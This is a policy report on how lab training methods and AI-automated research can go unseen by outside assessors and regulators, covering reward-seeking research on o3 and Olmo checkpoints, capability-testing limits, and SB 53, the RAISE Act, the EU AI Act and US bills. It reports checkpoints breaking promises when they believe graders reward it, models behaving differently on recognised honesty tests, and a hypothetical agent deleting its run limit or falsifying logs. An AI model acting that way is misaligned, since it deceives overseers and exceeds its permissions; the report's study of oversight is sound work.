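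A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late checkpoint often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning.

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as preferring one of two ways to write a loop. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend varied in strength. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply easier to influence with documents.

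The checkpoints had no safety training, so these results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In a later experiment, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference. If so, an assessor who learned only that a lab used RLVR couldn't infer that its model was a reward-seeker. vigji could run the experiment because Olmo's developers had published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but few outsiders could do the same with o3.

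A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In training, reward has the role of reproductive success. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the weight that training gives the answer, and bars mark averages. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A STaR-style filter gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so the average weight is 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the share of confident answers rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If the model learned to match the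 filtered answers exactly and the accuracy rates stayed the same, 88% of its answers would sound confident after five rounds. Yet the filter never checks for confidence.

*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests this on a simple system that chooses from a fixed list of actions. After training with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, traits that correlated positively with reward had become more common, and traits that correlated negatively had become rarer. The paper then applies the equation to small language models.

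Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, because it can help in almost every environment, whereas a trick for passing one kind of software test earns a reward only on that test.

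*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough. A toy model leaves out most of what happens in a real training run, so this is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment. But labs add environments to make their models more generally capable, and if the hypothesis is right, this could make reward-seeking more likely.

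Assessors would need information about training to predict these changes. The developers of a model called Beam, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common. They made better predictions by also considering how much the reward favoured each behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training increases the logarithm of its weight by

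Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A habit that appears in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05κη per batch. One that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains only 0.02κη, so a common habit with a slight advantage can spread faster at first than a rare one with a large advantage. To use the formula, an assessor needs an earlier checkpoint to measure π and the reward function to work out Ā. Labs rarely share either.

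### Internal use before an outside test

An outside test can come too late to assess the risks of a lab's own use of a model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that labs usually use a model internally for weeks or months before any public release. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking-related abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was publicly announced. A model can do a lot of AI research in six weeks, including work on training its successor.

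Publication adds a further delay. METR (2026) recorded its observations about an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. It found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D. These observations became public 47 days later, on 9 November. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate, they would have made about three months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. METR also thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but this view became public about 16 weeks after the date it applied to.

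When a lab keeps a training method secret, outside assessors have a harder time knowing when to test its models. The first model trained with the method will usually be internal, and an assessor who knows about neither has no reason to ask to test the model early.

### Whether testing the finished model is enough

An assessor could reasonably argue that a lab's training methods don't matter. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, the assessor can give it a simulated network and watch what it does. A model that succeeds is dangerous whether its ability came from STaR, SEAL or a better optimizer. With a direct test, the assessor also doesn't have to guess how well a method tested on small models works in a frontier model.

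This argument is strong when the model is fixed and the assessor can test the ability thoroughly. METR also focused on capability in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it thinks limited capability reduces the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models more than alignment does. A reward-seeking model that can't carry out a long plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. METR expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve.

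The tests also have to be hard enough to find the model's limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on what the model could do. After considering earlier trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was at least 24 times its lowest, and knowing whether training had rewarded similar cheating might have helped METR decide how to interpret the results.

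Rare behaviours are easier to miss. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. At that rate, a test covering 1,000 decisions would have a 2% chance of including one that the monitor would block. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need about 141,000 decisions. Many of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, but a dangerous behaviour that was equally rare would be just as hard to find. Information about training could help an assessor choose what to test. If a lab had trained its model with weak software tests, for example, the assessor could focus on tasks with similarly weak tests. If this made the behaviour 100 times more common, 1,000 decisions would have an 88% chance of including it.

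More testing may not reveal reward-seeking, because the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint broke only 9% of its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that recognises an honesty test is likely to form the same belief. Højmark and colleagues found similar behaviour in tests of reward-seeking. In one case, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers hand-picked these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

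A capability test also can't cover changes a lab makes later. If a lab used a method like SEAL to keep updating a model's weights, the model would gradually diverge from the version the assessor tested. Changing the scaffold can also have a large effect, without any new training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about three times as high on SWE-bench with the evolved scaffold as with the original, and an assessor who had tested only the original would have missed the difference. Repeating the test would solve this only if the assessor knew that something had changed.

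How long a result stays useful depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a lab's best model is 10 points below a danger threshold on the index from the forecasting example. The lab will reach the threshold in ten months if the score rises by 1 point a month, but in a little over five if it rises by 1.9. At the faster rate, less than four months remain after a 47-day delay before publication. An assessor who doesn't know that the lab has adopted a better training method may think more than eight months remain.

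Assessors therefore have the most reason to rely on capability tests when a model has been released with fixed weights, its scaffold is known and its abilities are well below the limits of the tests. They have the least reason to rely on them for a lab's newest internal model, especially if the lab keeps changing the scaffold and uses the model to build the next one. That model is also the most likely to have been trained with a method that outsiders don't know the lab is using.

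## What notification rules would catch

Outside assessors would have to guess less if labs were required to notify an authority of important changes. Any notification rule needs a trigger, the condition that makes it apply. The trigger can be a capability (what a model can do), an activity (how a lab uses AI), an assessed risk (what the lab concludes about the harm its models might cause) or an incident (something that has gone wrong). None of the main laws and bills in the US and the EU makes a change of training method a trigger by itself.

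### Which rules are in force

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it is now in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, says the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and treats an amending bill, A. 9449, as the Act's text.

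The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a code of practice explains how to comply with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way. The European Commission was due to start enforcement in August 2026.

Three bills are before the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's latest action as referral to two committees that day. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act dates from June, and George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act from late August. PRIA's tracking pages, *AI Incident Reporting Act* and *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, list both bills as introduced.

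U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) shows some pressure for a vote in September. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Assessed risk | Large developers | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | In force |
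| SB 53 | Incident | All frontier developers | The same office | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act | Assessed risk | Large developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | From January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Incident | All frontier developers | The same office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Incident | Companies that signed | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
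| FRONTIER Act | Assessed risk | Large developers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident | All frontier developers | The same official | 72 hours | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability or incident | Developers of models the Commerce Department designates | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Bill |
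| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Activity | Developers that agree to government testing | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | On request | Bill |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 320 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The EU's threshold for its safety duties is 10²⁵. University research that tests a self-improvement method on a model with 7 billion parameters is far below both thresholds, so the researchers don't have to report it under these laws.

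The two state laws count a developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, but also requires at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. This would cover a well-funded lab that has few customers because it keeps its best models for itself.

### Reports of assessed risk

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA legislation database, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, a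 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Faster AI research is not on that list. A lab's summary would cover it only if the lab concluded in its assessment that automating its research makes a loss of control more likely.

SB 53 also sets no minimum contents for a summary. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the state doesn't receive the evaluation data behind the summary and has no independent way to verify it. Because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment, a lab that never assessed its internal use would have nothing to summarise. That lab would probably be breaking another part of the law, though, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they assess and manage the risks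 of internal use.

Californians won't see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers replaced the public assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same rule. The main difference is that a developer needs the state's agreement to report less often, whereas in California it only has to inform the state of its schedule. New York also requires a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The statement must include "all the information required by the office", so officials might try to use it to ask about training.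 But every item the act lists concerns the company's identity, so a lab could object that the statement doesn't cover training methods.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add outside checks to the quarterly summaries. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would cover internal use as well as released models and report at least every six months. It could demand whatever unredacted records and access to staff and systems its work reasonably required.

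If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or internal use, as U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. A verifier with this much access could learn how a lab trains its models, but it would have to ask, because the lab would have no duty to disclose a new method unprompted.

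### Reports of incidents

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

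Only the fourth kind of incident on the list can occur without harm. The RAISE Act uses the same list but allows 72 hours for reporting instead of 15 days. Both laws allow only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would cover stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident would therefore require no harm.

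In the EU, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The reports must include a root cause analysis. If a training method had caused the harm, an authority would be most likely to learn of it from this analysis, but only after the harm had happened.

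### Reports of capabilities and activities

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring notice of self-improvement. It would require developers to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research, engineering or evaluation. The bill isn't limited to released models, so it could cover one that only employees use.

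Three conditions narrow this rule. The Commerce Department must have designated the model as one that could pose significant risks. The developer must know or reasonably believe that the acceleration could have serious implications for national security or public safety. And the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted", a term the bill doesn't define. On a strict reading, the rule would rarely apply, because nearly all of a lab's agents work from an instruction. On a looser reading, an agent is unprompted if it receives a general goal and works out the steps itself.

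U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran probably intends something close to the looser reading. His press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, describes the trigger as evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI. It also suggests that Congress would hear about such evidence within 48 hours, but the bill sets that deadline only for reports of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

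A report would have to describe the capability, when the developer discovered it, its likely implications and any relevant "causal or contextual information", which could include the training method. The government could not use the report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting rule. It could still act on the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

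The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is the only one of the three bills triggered by an activity. It would change the agreements under which NIST tests frontier models before release. NIST could sign an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to research and develop the model. The disclosure could include figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much AI work went ahead "without human review", and an explanation of the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

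In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, U.S. Representative George Whitesides describes Washington as "essentially flying blind" on how fast labs are handing research to machines. But MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports from Harrigan's office that testing would stay voluntary and the bill would create no new mandates for companies. A lab that didn't want to answer could decline to sign an agreement. NIST would then also lose the chance to test the lab's models, so a stricter condition could leave the government knowing less.

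An older federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper find that the Act provides no way to enforce such requests for systems a company uses only internally.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment

The state laws explicitly mention internal use, but the EU AI Act doesn't, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to such use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

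The argument for coverage starts from Article 2(1), which applies the act to companies that put an AI system into service. The act defines this to include supplying a system for one's own use. The article also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems whose output people use in the EU. If a lab's internal agent in California wrote code for a product sold in France, the lab might come under the act even if it never released the agent. Kwon and Casper add that a general-purpose model can come under the act once a developer builds it into an AI system.

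The main objections come from two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An internal model that helps build its successor could plausibly fall under all three exclusions.

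Each objection can be answered. A model that also repairs customer software or helps the legal department isn't used only for research. And if internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exemption for earlier research ends when employees start to rely on the system. The objections are harder to answer for a model that does only AI research, which is the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

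Pistillo notes that the code of practice lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. That listing would be strange if the law the code explains didn't cover internal research models at all. But even a ruling that the law covers them might produce few notices. The detailed report on a model is due when the developer puts the model on the market, and for internal systems the main document is the lab's general safety framework. Developers have to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material.

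Under the act's documentation rules, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market must keep technical documentation of how it trained the model and the main design choices it made. The AI Office can request this documentation, but an official would first need a reason to ask.

### One method under all the rules

Suppose a lab in California with an office in New York had $8 billion in revenue last year and has spent $20 billion on AI development over three years. It sells its models in the EU, has signed the code of practice, and lets NIST test models before release. Its newest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose also that Congress has passed all three bills as written and that the Commerce Department has designated the model. The FRONTIER Act would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so this example compares only their wording.

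In March, the lab hires two researchers who developed a method similar to SEAL and starts using the method in post-training. As in SEAL, the model writes training notes, and short trial runs show which ones to keep. Engineers choose the settings and start every run. Employees use the resulting model for months before any release.

No rule requires a notice about the hiring or the new method. The lab owes California, New York and the Commerce Department quarterly summaries, as it did before March. A typical summary might name the internal model, describe its use in coding and research, rate the risk as low and list the safeguards. The rules let the lab judge whether the method affects the risk, and the summary would mention the method only if the lab thought it did. The lab would have good reason to check, since SEAL's forgetting might extend to safety training.

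The AI Incident Reporting Act wouldn't apply either, because the model helps improve an AI system only by writing notes when engineers tell it to.

NIST might learn something by asking, but the answer would depend on what the lab counted as using AI in development. Suppose the model wrote 2 million training notes and people read 2,000 of them. If the lab counted every note, it would report that 99.9% of this use had no human review. If it counted only research tasks, such as designing experiments or choosing settings, it could truthfully report 0%, because engineers still did all of those. The bill calls for an explanation of the estimate, which would help an official notice the difference.

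When the lab releases the model, SB 53 requires a public report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also has to summarise its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require the lab to say how it trained the model. The EU documentation would have to cover the training process, but the lab might give only a phrase such as "fine-tuning on model-generated data" unless the AI Office asked for more.

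The compute used by the method could bring a smaller model under the rules. Suppose the lab pretrains another model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on the new method. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the US threshold, so the lab's duties extend to that model. The laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to a model, but it's unclear whether they count trial runs on copies that the lab throws away. A method like SEAL discards most of its trial runs, so whether those runs count could determine whether the rules cover a model at all.

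In September, the lab hands the method to AI agents, which choose how many notes to write, set the learning rate, launch the runs and decide which results to keep. An engineer reads a weekly summary. The same training method is now part of partially automated AI R&D.

The lab still has to submit quarterly summaries, and this time it has more reason to mention the change. Its SB 53 framework has to cover risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and an agent that can start training runs has more opportunities to do that. A careful lab would report that agents now launch post-training runs, what they can access and how people supervise them, though a less careful one could repeat its previous summary if its assessment hadn't changed. If the handover came the day after a summary, the authorities might not hear of it for three months.

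The AI Incident Reporting Act might now require a notice within seven days. Under the strict reading, the agents are still following an instruction to run post-training, so the lab reports nothing. Under the looser reading, they have shown that they can improve an advanced AI system without detailed direction. The lab would then have to decide whether the agents accelerate research "materially" and whether this could have serious implications. If it decided yes on both, its report would describe what the agents can do, when the lab found out, the likely consequences and probably the method they run.

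The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would catch the handover most directly, but only if NIST asked. If agents had launched 900 of the last 1,000 runs and people had reviewed 150 of those beforehand, the lab would report that 75% of all runs went ahead without human review. But the bill covers only the development of a model that NIST is about to test. If the lab never submitted its internal model for testing, NIST would learn of it only as a tool used to build a later model.

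| Rule | People run the method | Agents run the method |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The usual quarterly summary, which need not mention the method | The same summary, which should mention the agents if the lab's assessment does |
| EU AI Act and code | Training documentation on request after release | The same, plus a reassessment if the act covers internal use and the lab considers the change material |
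| FRONTIER Act | The usual quarterly summary; a verifier could ask about training | The same, with a verifier's report at least every six months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nothing | A report within seven days on a loose reading of "unprompted", nothing on a strict one |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | An estimate of AI use, if NIST asks | An estimate that includes the agents' unreviewed runs, if NIST asks |

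Suppose in October an agent deletes a limit on the number of runs it may start, and leaves a code comment saying this is more efficient. Some of STOP's improvers removed restrictions in a similar way. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would probably require no incident report, because the agent hid nothing and the lab didn't lose control of it. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to "circumvent safeguards" whether or not the model deceives anyone, so the lab would probably have to report within seven days. If the agent had also falsified its logs, the other three could require a report too, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

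### Why the method itself goes unreported

The rules mostly use training to decide which models they cover. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when it explains how to count operations toward the threshold. Once a model is above the threshold, the lab's duties depend on risks, releases and incidents, and the lab can change training methods without affecting any of these.

Rules about modified models might not fill the gap. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer defines that term in its own framework. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as a new feature or the release of its weights. If a lab used a SEAL-like method to update a released model every week, the model's weights could change a great deal while customers kept using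 it the same way. The bill tells the Commerce Department to write more detailed criteria within 180 days, but those criteria would have to fit the bill's definition.

Kwon and Casper identify the same weakness in the state laws, which don't specify which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between regular reports. The laws also require labs to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. Kwon and Casper argue that such rules inherit product regulation's assumption that a company finishes a product and then sells it. An internal model that helps train its own next version may never be finished in that sense.

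Other parts of the laws don't help much. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a summary that leaves out a training method may still be accurate. Whistleblower protections cover California employees who report a violation, and staff responsible for risk who report a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who knows only that the lab has adopted a new method has no violation or danger of that kind to report.

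### The case for leaving methods out

There are good reasons for these rules to focus on results. If labs assess their models well, a dangerous new method will raise the assessed risk. The weakness of this argument is that a lab may not look for an effect it doesn't expect, such as reward-seeking.

A law that named methods would also go out of date quickly. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law" and relies on licensed verifiers instead. A law written in 2022 that described STaR by its hints and restarts would not have covered DeepSeek's R1-Zero. A lab could avoid a rule about SEAL even more easily by using only the half of the method that takes less compute.

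This is a strong argument against naming methods like SEAL in a statute, but a much weaker one against rules based on activities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act names no method, and its question about work without human review would still apply if labs replaced all their current methods. Congress could require such disclosure, as IFP has proposed for how labs manage the risks of automated AI R&D. The rule would need careful wording, because most labs already train on model-written text. If it covered any use of such text, it would apply to nearly every model, and officials would learn very little from it.

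Too many notices could also hide the important ones. If ten labs each tried 20 changes to their training a week and had to report all of them, they would file 10,400 notices a year. At two hours per notice, reviewing them would occupy about 12 full-time officials. Quarterly summaries from the same labs would total 40 a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the bill already gives the new Under Secretary, including reviewing every developer's reports, licensing verifiers and writing several sets of regulations within 180 days. Moran's bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise "undue reporting burden". A rule limited to methods that a lab adopts permanently, or to the point at which agents take over a training process, would produce far fewer notices, but labs and officials would then argue about what counts as permanent or as taking over.

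Drafters also worry about trade secrets, and the bills and laws already include protections for them. Developers can redact public documents, and both states keep internal-use summaries confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a public report would have to give the Commerce Department the full version. A confidential notice about a training method could work the same way.

Confidential notices could still leak. An office that held descriptions of every lab's best methods would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff could later take jobs at the labs. The FRONTIER Act would also let any state's attorney general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-risk summaries, so up to 50 more offices could hold copies. The more a notice revealed about how a method works, the more a leak would harm the lab. Officials who only wanted to know whether agents had started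 launching training runs wouldn't need the settings those agents chose.

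## Ways to make absorbed methods visible to outsiders

Researchers and policy groups have proposed other ways to show outsiders what happens inside frontier labs, such as published metrics and on-site auditors. Most try to track the automation of research. Whether they would also expose an absorbed method depends a lot on whether people or AI systems run it, because a method like SEAL can change what a model learns while people still start every run.

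### Metrics of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that draw on experiments, staff surveys, work records and company accounts. Labs would collect most of them and could publish them or share the sensitive ones only with auditors and officials.

Compute efficiency is the metric most likely to change when a lab adopts a better training method. It resembles a compute-equivalent gain for the whole lab, expressed as a yearly percentage. For example, if reaching a given score took 100,000 GPU-hours last year and takes 40,000 now, the reduction is 60%. Chan and colleagues warn that the metric doesn't show whether the cause is better algorithms, better data or larger training runs.

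IFP also wants companies to publish what caused their growth in effective compute, broken down into pretraining, post-training, algorithms, data, distillation and scaffolds. Suppose a lab's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, with pretraining contributing a factor of 2, data 1.5 and post-training 3.33. On a logarithmic scale, post-training accounts for log 3.33 / log 10, or 52%, of the growth. If its share was 20% the year before, outsiders would know to ask what had changed in post-training.

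An accurate breakdown could also hide the change. A SEAL-like method is an algorithm that writes data during post-training, so the lab could list its gain under algorithms, data or post-training, or split it among them. The shares also depend on the order in which the lab counts its improvements, because methods overlap. IFP's list includes training data, which might reveal a new supply of model-written text but not how the lab selects it.

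Once agents run a method, a list of what they may do without approval would be more useful, because it would show whether they can start training runs. Labs have to set these permissions anyway, so the list would take little work to compile. But it would show only the formal rule, and a lab could require approval for every run and have someone grant it after a two-second glance. Outsiders would also find most of the 14 metrics hard to verify, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

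### Regular confidential filings

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make reporting compulsory. Its reporting schedule is modeled on US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between. The rule would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. They would report to a federal regulator on their automated research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in it.

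The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person reviewed. A developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research its agents replaced, would only supplement these figures. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but not truthful disclosures or errors that the developer corrects in good faith.

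If a lab handed a SEAL-like method to agents, the regulator could hear about it within days, because the lab must report changes in automation. If people ran the method instead, the lab would have nothing to file, though an examiner might still find it in the lab's records while investigating something else.

A lab-wide average could also hide a handover of post-training to agents. Suppose post-training uses 2% of a lab's research compute, none of it autonomously, and agents autonomously use 30% of the rest. If agents take over all of post-training, the lab's autonomous share rises from 29.4% to 31.4%. Few readers would guess from a two-point rise that agents now decide what the next model learns. ARI's filings would separate research into four broad categories, which helps only if the category containing post-training is fairly small.

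The main cost may fall on the government, which would need secure storage and staff who understand the filings.

### Reports on internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses training more directly. Charnock and colleagues want developers to say which privileged tasks their internal models perform, such as generating training data, and how long the models work without human steering. They also ask what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. This is one of four questions they would prioritise because the answers are useful and the burden on companies is small.

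Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. They would also report any new privileged use, even if they thought their existing safety case covered it. This would catch the first time a lab let a model write its own training data, whether people or agents ran the process.

Later changes would be easier to miss. Most labs could already say that their models write code, run evaluations and generate training data, and that would still be true after they adopted SEAL. Review rates can also hide an important change, because a lab that reviews 950 of 1,000 pipeline changes can report 95% even if the other 50 include the one that matters most. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the reports, but they don't estimate it, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the contents.

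Maheshwari and colleagues' guidance for the reports that existing laws require is stricter about new training. Their test covers an internal system that poses more risk than any the developer has released. A model could qualify because new reinforcement learning environments made it much more capable, or because novel training made misalignment harder to rule out. If the change invalidated any part of the developer's safety case, an update would be due within 14 days. Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not count.

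Labs can easily use the word "novel" to avoid disclosing a method they have absorbed, since somebody has already published it. A lab could argue that training on a model's own filtered answers has been familiar since 2022, even if nobody has tried it at the lab's scale. Maheshwari and colleagues reduce this problem by asking developers to explain any evidence they omit and to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. They also ask whether training has made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, a question a lab would have to answer even if the method was old.

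### Auditors and officials inside labs

Auditors who can read training records depend much less on how a lab words its reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. He wrote that they would help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That description covers a method like SEAL.

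Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), so METR might still be unable to name an absorbed method.

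OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

Gyges argues that METR can't act as a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last objection seems the strongest, because it would apply to any evaluator that a lab voluntarily invites.

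Government staff could have legal powers that a lab can't withdraw. ARI proposes teams modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, and IFP wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to place people inside labs. IFP would give the centre at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about the centre's independence.

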